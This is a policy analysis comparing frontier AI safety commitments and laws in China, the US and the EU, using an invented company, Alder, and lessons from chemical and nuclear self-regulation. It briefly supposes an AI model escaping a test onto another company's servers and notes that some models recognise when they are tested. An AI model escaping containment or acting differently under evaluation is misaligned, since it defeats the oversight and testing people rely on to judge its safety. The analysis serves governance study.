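No leading Chinese company appears to have published a safety framework of its own by late 2026. The only exception is Shanghai AI Laboratory, if it counts as a developer. The evidence is strongest for the three Chinese companies that have joined the Seoul commitments. None of them had a framework in December 2025, and Zhipu still had none in June 2026. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which never promised to publish a framework and whose July 2025 disclosures may contain some of the information that one would.

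Differences in law probably explain why Chinese developers publish fewer safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Chinese law requires registration and now ethics committees, but not a public document with thresholds. Some people who spoke to the Asia Society blamed US limits on computing power, which leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for tests. Those limits may explain why they test less, but not why they publish fewer thresholds, since writing one down takes very little computing power.

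### The dialogue with the United States

American companies often justify the speed of their AI development by pointing to China, so an agreement between the two governments could affect companies' safety measures in both countries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

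Company practices are on the agenda for US-China talks on AI. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he also mentioned responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. These discussions would not oblige DeepSeek or OpenAI to run a particular test or share its results.

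Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That agreement concerns armies rather than developers. It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a separate session.

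The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The analyst Paul Triolo argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own large companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on.

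If Alder-4 escaped from a test in California and entered a Chinese company's servers, Alder might have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, but no federal statute would require it to tell the White House. The US government could then learn of the incident from China, through a channel meant for the US to warn China.

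## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, companies still decide for themselves when the severe risks of a frontier model become unacceptable. The cases differ much more in who can question that decision and in what a company loses by ignoring its own rules. The table compares the cases on the four questions from the first section.

| Case | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | Can the company change its promise? |
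|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | The company, choosing from the UK government's list of practices | Researchers who read the published policies | Bad publicity | Yes, freely |
| Seoul, 2024 | The company, under eight shared commitments | Researchers, journalists and campaigners | Bad publicity | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks | The company | The company, and outsiders it admits | Lost trust, and fines where state law applies | Yes, and both have |
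| Paris, New Delhi and the Paris Call | The company, under broad principles | Readers of whatever it publishes | Bad publicity | Yes |
| EU code | The company, for risks the code names; the AI Office can object | The AI Office, and outside testers the company chooses | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or lost access to the market, if it also breaches the AI Act | Yes, but it must send the AI Office the new version and its reasons |
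| State laws | The company, on ten listed subjects | Attorneys general, an office in New York, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days |
| White House pledges | The company | Nobody in 2023; under the Accord, an auditor the company hires and its own directors | Nothing under the pledges, but possible FTC action over false claims | Yes |
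| China | The company for severe risks, the state for content | The regulator for content, mostly the company itself for severe risks | Nothing under the commitments, but content failures can keep a service off the market | Yes, for the commitments |

Under most of these texts, a company tests its model, reduces the dangers it finds, makes somebody responsible for the work, and tells outsiders something about it. The New Delhi commitments are the clearest exception, since a company can keep them without testing for severe risks. The texts are similar partly because of borrowing. The UK government based six of its nine processes on the 2023 White House pledge, and the Chinese commitments share some wording with the Seoul ones.

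These texts borrow from each other and have the same gaps, and none of them states how dangerous a model is allowed to be. They differ more on when a company has to stop. The Seoul commitments and the EU code describe a point at which a company must not go ahead, but the White House pledges and the Chinese commitments do not. The state laws enforce a promise to stop only if the company has made one.

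Since 2023, governments and companies have added many more checks than standards. Illinois will require auditors, six companies have promised to hire them, and Anthropic and OpenAI are admitting embedded evaluators. Most of these outsiders check whether a company follows its own rules, so they can make strict rules more reliable but can't do much about weak ones.

### One broken promise under five regimes

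Suppose Alder, the invented company, now takes in $2 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI over three years, making it large enough for every law discussed here to apply. Under its framework, Alder may sell a model that gets into three of the ten replica networks only if a program monitors the model's conversations for signs of an attack.

Alder-4 gets into four. The monitoring program is a month late and a competitor is about to launch, so Alder releases the model on 1 June without the program. The company says publicly that it has followed its framework. Nobody has been hurt, and only a few dozen employees know.

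If Alder has made only the Seoul commitments, outsiders will probably learn of the breach from an employee or a journalist, perhaps months later, if at all. The commitments set no deadline for reporting and do not protect employees who speak up. Alder might then receive a critical open letter, as Google DeepMind did over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could answer that it had judged the remaining risk acceptable.

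Under the EU code, the AI Office should receive a Model Report by 1 June. An honest report would show four successful intrusions, and the office would already have a framework that requires monitoring at three. An official who read both documents could notice the breach that day. If Alder lied in the report, the office could discover the breach only by testing the model itself or hearing from an employee through its secure inbox.

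The Commission could then order Alder to add the monitoring or restrict the model, or fine it up to $60 million, 3% of its turnover. But it can fine Alder only for breaching the AI Act, so Alder could argue that its other safeguards were sufficient. The process may also be slow, as it has been for OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents.

California's Senate Bill 53 would make that defence harder, because a company violates the law by failing to follow its own framework. However, the state might have no document that shows the failure. The release is not a critical safety incident under the law, so Alder doesn't have to report it as one, and the transparency report due on 1 June would repeat the false claim. The Attorney General would depend on Alder's employees, some of whom the law protects, to reveal the failure.

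California could fine Alder up to $1 million for ignoring the framework and perhaps another $1 million for the false statement, together about nine hours of Alder's revenue. In Illinois, an auditor would look for this kind of breach, but might not arrive until Alder had been selling the model for most of a year.

Under the White House Accord, people inside Alder should learn of the breach quickly. The internal team would see that a control was missing, and the auditor should notice too and tell the independent directors. The directors could insist on the monitoring program or accept the chief executive's excuses. Nobody would have to tell the public or the government. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported in October 2026 that nothing released by then had given the federal task force a role in enforcing the Accord. Alder's main legal problem would be its false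 statement, which the FTC could treat as deceptive if it misled customers.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required a developer of Alder's size to have a licensed verifier, so a well-informed outsider would have been in place before the release. The verifier must report at least every six months. The U.S. House text requires it to send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so Alder could not hold a report back or ask for softer wording first. If the verifier does its job, the government should therefore know what happened by December at the latest. It would probably not know within 72 hours, because the bill's definition of a critical safety incident does not cover a release above a threshold.

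Each day of a continuing violation would count separately under the bill, so after 90 days Alder could owe $90 million. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports, could also ask a court to order Alder to comply. A court order may matter more than the fine, because it could force Alder to add the monitoring program. The commerce secretary could suspend the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and four networks out of ten might not be enough evidence for that.

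A large fine deters little if the company doesn't expect to be caught. Suppose Alder earns an extra $20 million by releasing the model a month early. The EU's $60 million fine makes this unprofitable only if Alder thinks its chance of paying is more than one in three. With California's $2 million fine, the early release would be profitable even if the state caught Alder every time. The bill's $90 million fine would require a chance of only about two in nine, and the verifier would make Alder much more likely to be caught.

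Alder could also have avoided the breach by rewriting its framework on 31 May, because none of the five regimes requires advance permission for such a change.

### What the promises are for

Company commitments can play five roles. They can be a stopgap until there is a law, a source of legal text, evidence that a company complies with a law, a basis for enforcement, or a substitute for law. A set of commitments can play several of these roles, and its roles can change.

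The Bletchley policies and the first White House pledge began as stopgaps, but neither had an end date. In the UK, the promised law never came, so ministers now treat voluntary testing partly as a substitute.

The Seoul commitments are the best example of commitments that later legal texts drew on. They were based in part on the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, and much of their content reappears in the EU code and the state laws: thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, and a named person or team responsible for the work. China's 2024 commitments may also be written into law, as earlier industry pledges there were.

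The EU code serves mainly as evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Under the three state laws, a company's framework is a basis for enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI operate under both the EU code and state law, so their frameworks have both roles.

The White House Accord is harder to classify. It could be a stopgap, since its text allows for later legislation, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation, according to El Cronista. As long as he holds that position, the Accord substitutes for federal law. Internationally, the New Delhi commitments and the Paris Call substitute for the shared thresholds that governments planned in Seoul.

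### Four views on who should lead

#### Companies hold the knowledge

The case for letting companies lead is that they understand the models best. The National Law Review argues that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that detailed safeguard rules could quickly become obsolete. Events in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature would have needed much longer and might have written its rule for a different kind of failure.

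Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, has pointed to finance, where regulators and companies worked out risk models together. Finance also shows the limits of this view. International banking rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The results varied so widely that regulators agreed on a floor in 2017. Banks could still use their own models, but the risk-weighted assets they calculated could not fall below 72.5% of what a standard method would give.

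Knowing how a model works also does not entitle a company to decide how much danger other people should accept. Companies may also be losing that knowledge. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, warns in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. If developers no longer understand this either, they have a weaker claim to make that decision.

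#### Commitments prepare the way for law

Yoshua Bengio and Tino Cuéllar both welcomed the Seoul commitments as a step towards something larger. According to Tech Monitor (2024), Cuéllar expected such efforts to play "a central role in strengthening effective governance". Voluntary rules let legislators see what companies can do before making it compulsory. To follow these rules, companies also assign staff, write documents and set up routines that a law can later rely on. California's governor signed the state's law 16 months after the Seoul summit, which is fast for a new field of regulation.

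Companies that already bear the cost of a safety measure have a reason to want their competitors to bear it too. For example, OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require outside audits of AI models, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports.

But companies may also make promises to prevent a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model companies that restrain themselves just enough to make campaigning for regulation no longer worthwhile for the public. They found that US companies cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups was higher, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. Voluntary restraint can therefore be real and still delay a stricter law. The UK's experience fits this account, although ministers' concern about investment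 and relations with Washington also explains the delay.

#### Governments must set the standard

A company's threshold affects people who are not its customers and have no say in setting it. If Alder underestimates the danger of Alder-4, a town may lose its water supply while Alder keeps the revenue. A government can consider both the town's loss and Alder's revenue, and it can apply one threshold to Alder and its competitor Birch, so neither gains by choosing a looser one. It may also know things about attackers that companies do not. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk.

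His American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, shows how this could work. Alder would have to give the National Security Agency access to Alder-4 before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take another 30. Alder could generally release it only after following the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. That exception would protect companies from endless delay, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency lacked the staff to finish on time.

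*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two other proposals that would give the government a stronger role than the FRONTIER Act would. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI, the federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve. Under such a law, a company could slow down without wondering whether its American competitors would do the same.

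This view is weak because no government has yet written the standard it calls for. In Seoul, ministers promised to work on shared thresholds but produced none. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues regard that delay as the act's biggest problem. They also say that even Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

#### Only an international agreement can hold competitors together

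If Alder is in California and Birch is in Shanghai, an American law that slows Alder may simply give Birch the lead. The payoff example in the section on Anthropic and OpenAI then applies to countries as well as companies. An agreement could give both governments a reason to restrain their own developers, if each could check that the other was doing the same.

The strongest precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a company could not move abroad to escape the rules and still keep its customers. An agreement on AI could perhaps restrict access to advanced AI chips in a similar way, because they come from few suppliers. But inspectors have no test for dangerous capabilities comparable to the laboratory tests that identify banned chemicals.

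The word "only" is also too strong. The EU and California can regulate foreign developers that want to sell there, so a government with a large market can restrain some competitors without a treaty. Such laws do not apply to developers that stay out of the market, and they have less effect on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

The arguments for company leadership depend partly on whether companies keep voluntary rules, and other industries have tested this for much longer than AI developers. Chemical companies began the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted common principles and codes of practice for areas such as pollution prevention and process safety.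 For years they assessed their own progress, without outside inspectors or explicit penalties.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme improved faster than other companies. They used the emissions that facilities must report to the US government, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To allow for differences between plants, they compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a plant of its size and type.

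Members did not improve faster, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted relatively heavily were also more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because they had more to gain from its reputation. King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

Companies chose whether to join, so differences between members and non-members may have causes other than the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and got a worse result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

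The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly 70%. The difference may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

If so, AI developers would probably be better at preventing theft of their weights than at preventing harm to people outside the company. There is not yet enough published evidence to test this, because companies disclose so little about their security. But the chemical results are a reason to examine risks separately, since a single programme may reduce some risks but not others.

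### Self-regulation at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's case study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on interviews and industry documents. The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

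INPO sends a team of experienced staff, including people from other companies, to each plant every year or two. They watch operators at work for about two weeks and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It does not publish the grades, but for years it presented them at a private meeting of chief executives, so everyone there knew whose plant had the worst grade. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance costs.

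Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign that something has gone wrong in a plant, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline. But Rees had no similar plants outside INPO for comparison, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after the accident, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to INPO and how much to the regulator.

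Rees describes how INPO and the government regulator worked together in the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives left. The plant did not restart until 1989. The company made serious changes only after the regulator had used its power to close the plant.

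Both industries had codes, a strong trade body and a disaster that threatened every company's reputation. The nuclear industry also had inspectors, consequences for poor performance, and a regulator that could close a plant. The comparison supports the view that companies' knowledge is useful, because INPO's inspectors noticed things that officials missed. It gives little support to the idea that companies can regulate themselves without government backing.

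### Enforced self-regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe an arrangement between company rules and ordinary regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They call it "enforced self-regulation", and it has five parts:

- Each company writes rules to suit its own operations.
- A public agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak.
- An independent group inside the company checks whether staff follow them.
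- The agency checks that this internal group is doing its job.
- The state can punish a company for breaking the rules it wrote.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that such rules fit a company better than a general law and can change faster. Staff may also take them more seriously because their own company wrote them. The company still cannot satisfy the agency with an empty promise or break a good one without penalty.

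The early Responsible Care programme had company measures but no approval, outside checking or punishment. INPO does not match the five parts exactly, because the nuclear regulator wrote many detailed rules itself rather than only enforcing INPO's. But the nuclear system similarly combined inspectors who knew the work with an agency that could act when persuasion failed.

Today's AI rules each contain some of the parts. California can punish a company for ignoring its framework, but no official has to approve the framework first. Under the Accord, a company has an internal team and an auditor, but no agency checks on them. The EU comes closest, because the AI Office receives the framework, can object to it and run its own tests. But a company does not have to wait for approval, and it can be fined only for breaching the Act.

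The FRONTIER Act would fill several of the gaps by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and penalizing companies that ignored their own rules. Private verifiers would do much of the work that Ayres and Braithwaite give to the agency, so much would depend on how carefully the government licensed them. The full text of Trahan's revised version was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

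Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that approving separate rules for every company could overwhelm an agency. This is less of a problem for frontier AI, since so few companies build frontier models. A more serious problem is that an agency might take six months to approve a framework for a model that the company replaces in four. The agency could deal with this by approving the thresholds and the decision procedure in advance and letting the company update individual tests.

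### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

When INPO began, most American nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions, often at prices that state officials set. They therefore lost nothing by explaining to each other how they had prevented accidents. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a description of how a model fails may reveal how it works. A private meeting of their chief executives could also raise antitrust problems.

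The nuclear industry could also measure its progress by tracking shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures, and the roughly 100 American reactors were similar enough to compare. Frontier developers have no agreed equivalent measures. A company may report few incidents because it is safe or because it isn't looking for them. Testing is also difficult because some models can recognise tests, a problem nuclear inspectors did not have with reactors.

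INPO's influence also depended on nuclear companies' belief that an accident at one would hurt them all, and it is unclear how strongly AI developers feel the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their controls after the July attack, which suggests that one company's accident can change another's behaviour. But an AI company may also hope to win customers from a competitor whose model has caused harm, whereas nuclear operators could hardly expect to gain from a meltdown elsewhere.

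The lack of a strong regulator is the difference governments could most easily change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed every American nuclear plant and could close any of them. No American agency has that authority over frontier models in general, although MONITOR would create it. Without such an agency, an INPO for AI could complain about a company but not make it change, as was true of INPO at Peach Bottom before March 1987.

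National authority would still not be enough for every case. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded an international association with members on both sides of the Cold War, so rivalry between governments does not rule out inspections by other companies. But a reactor stays in one country, where the government can shut it down. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, neither the developer nor its government can recall them.
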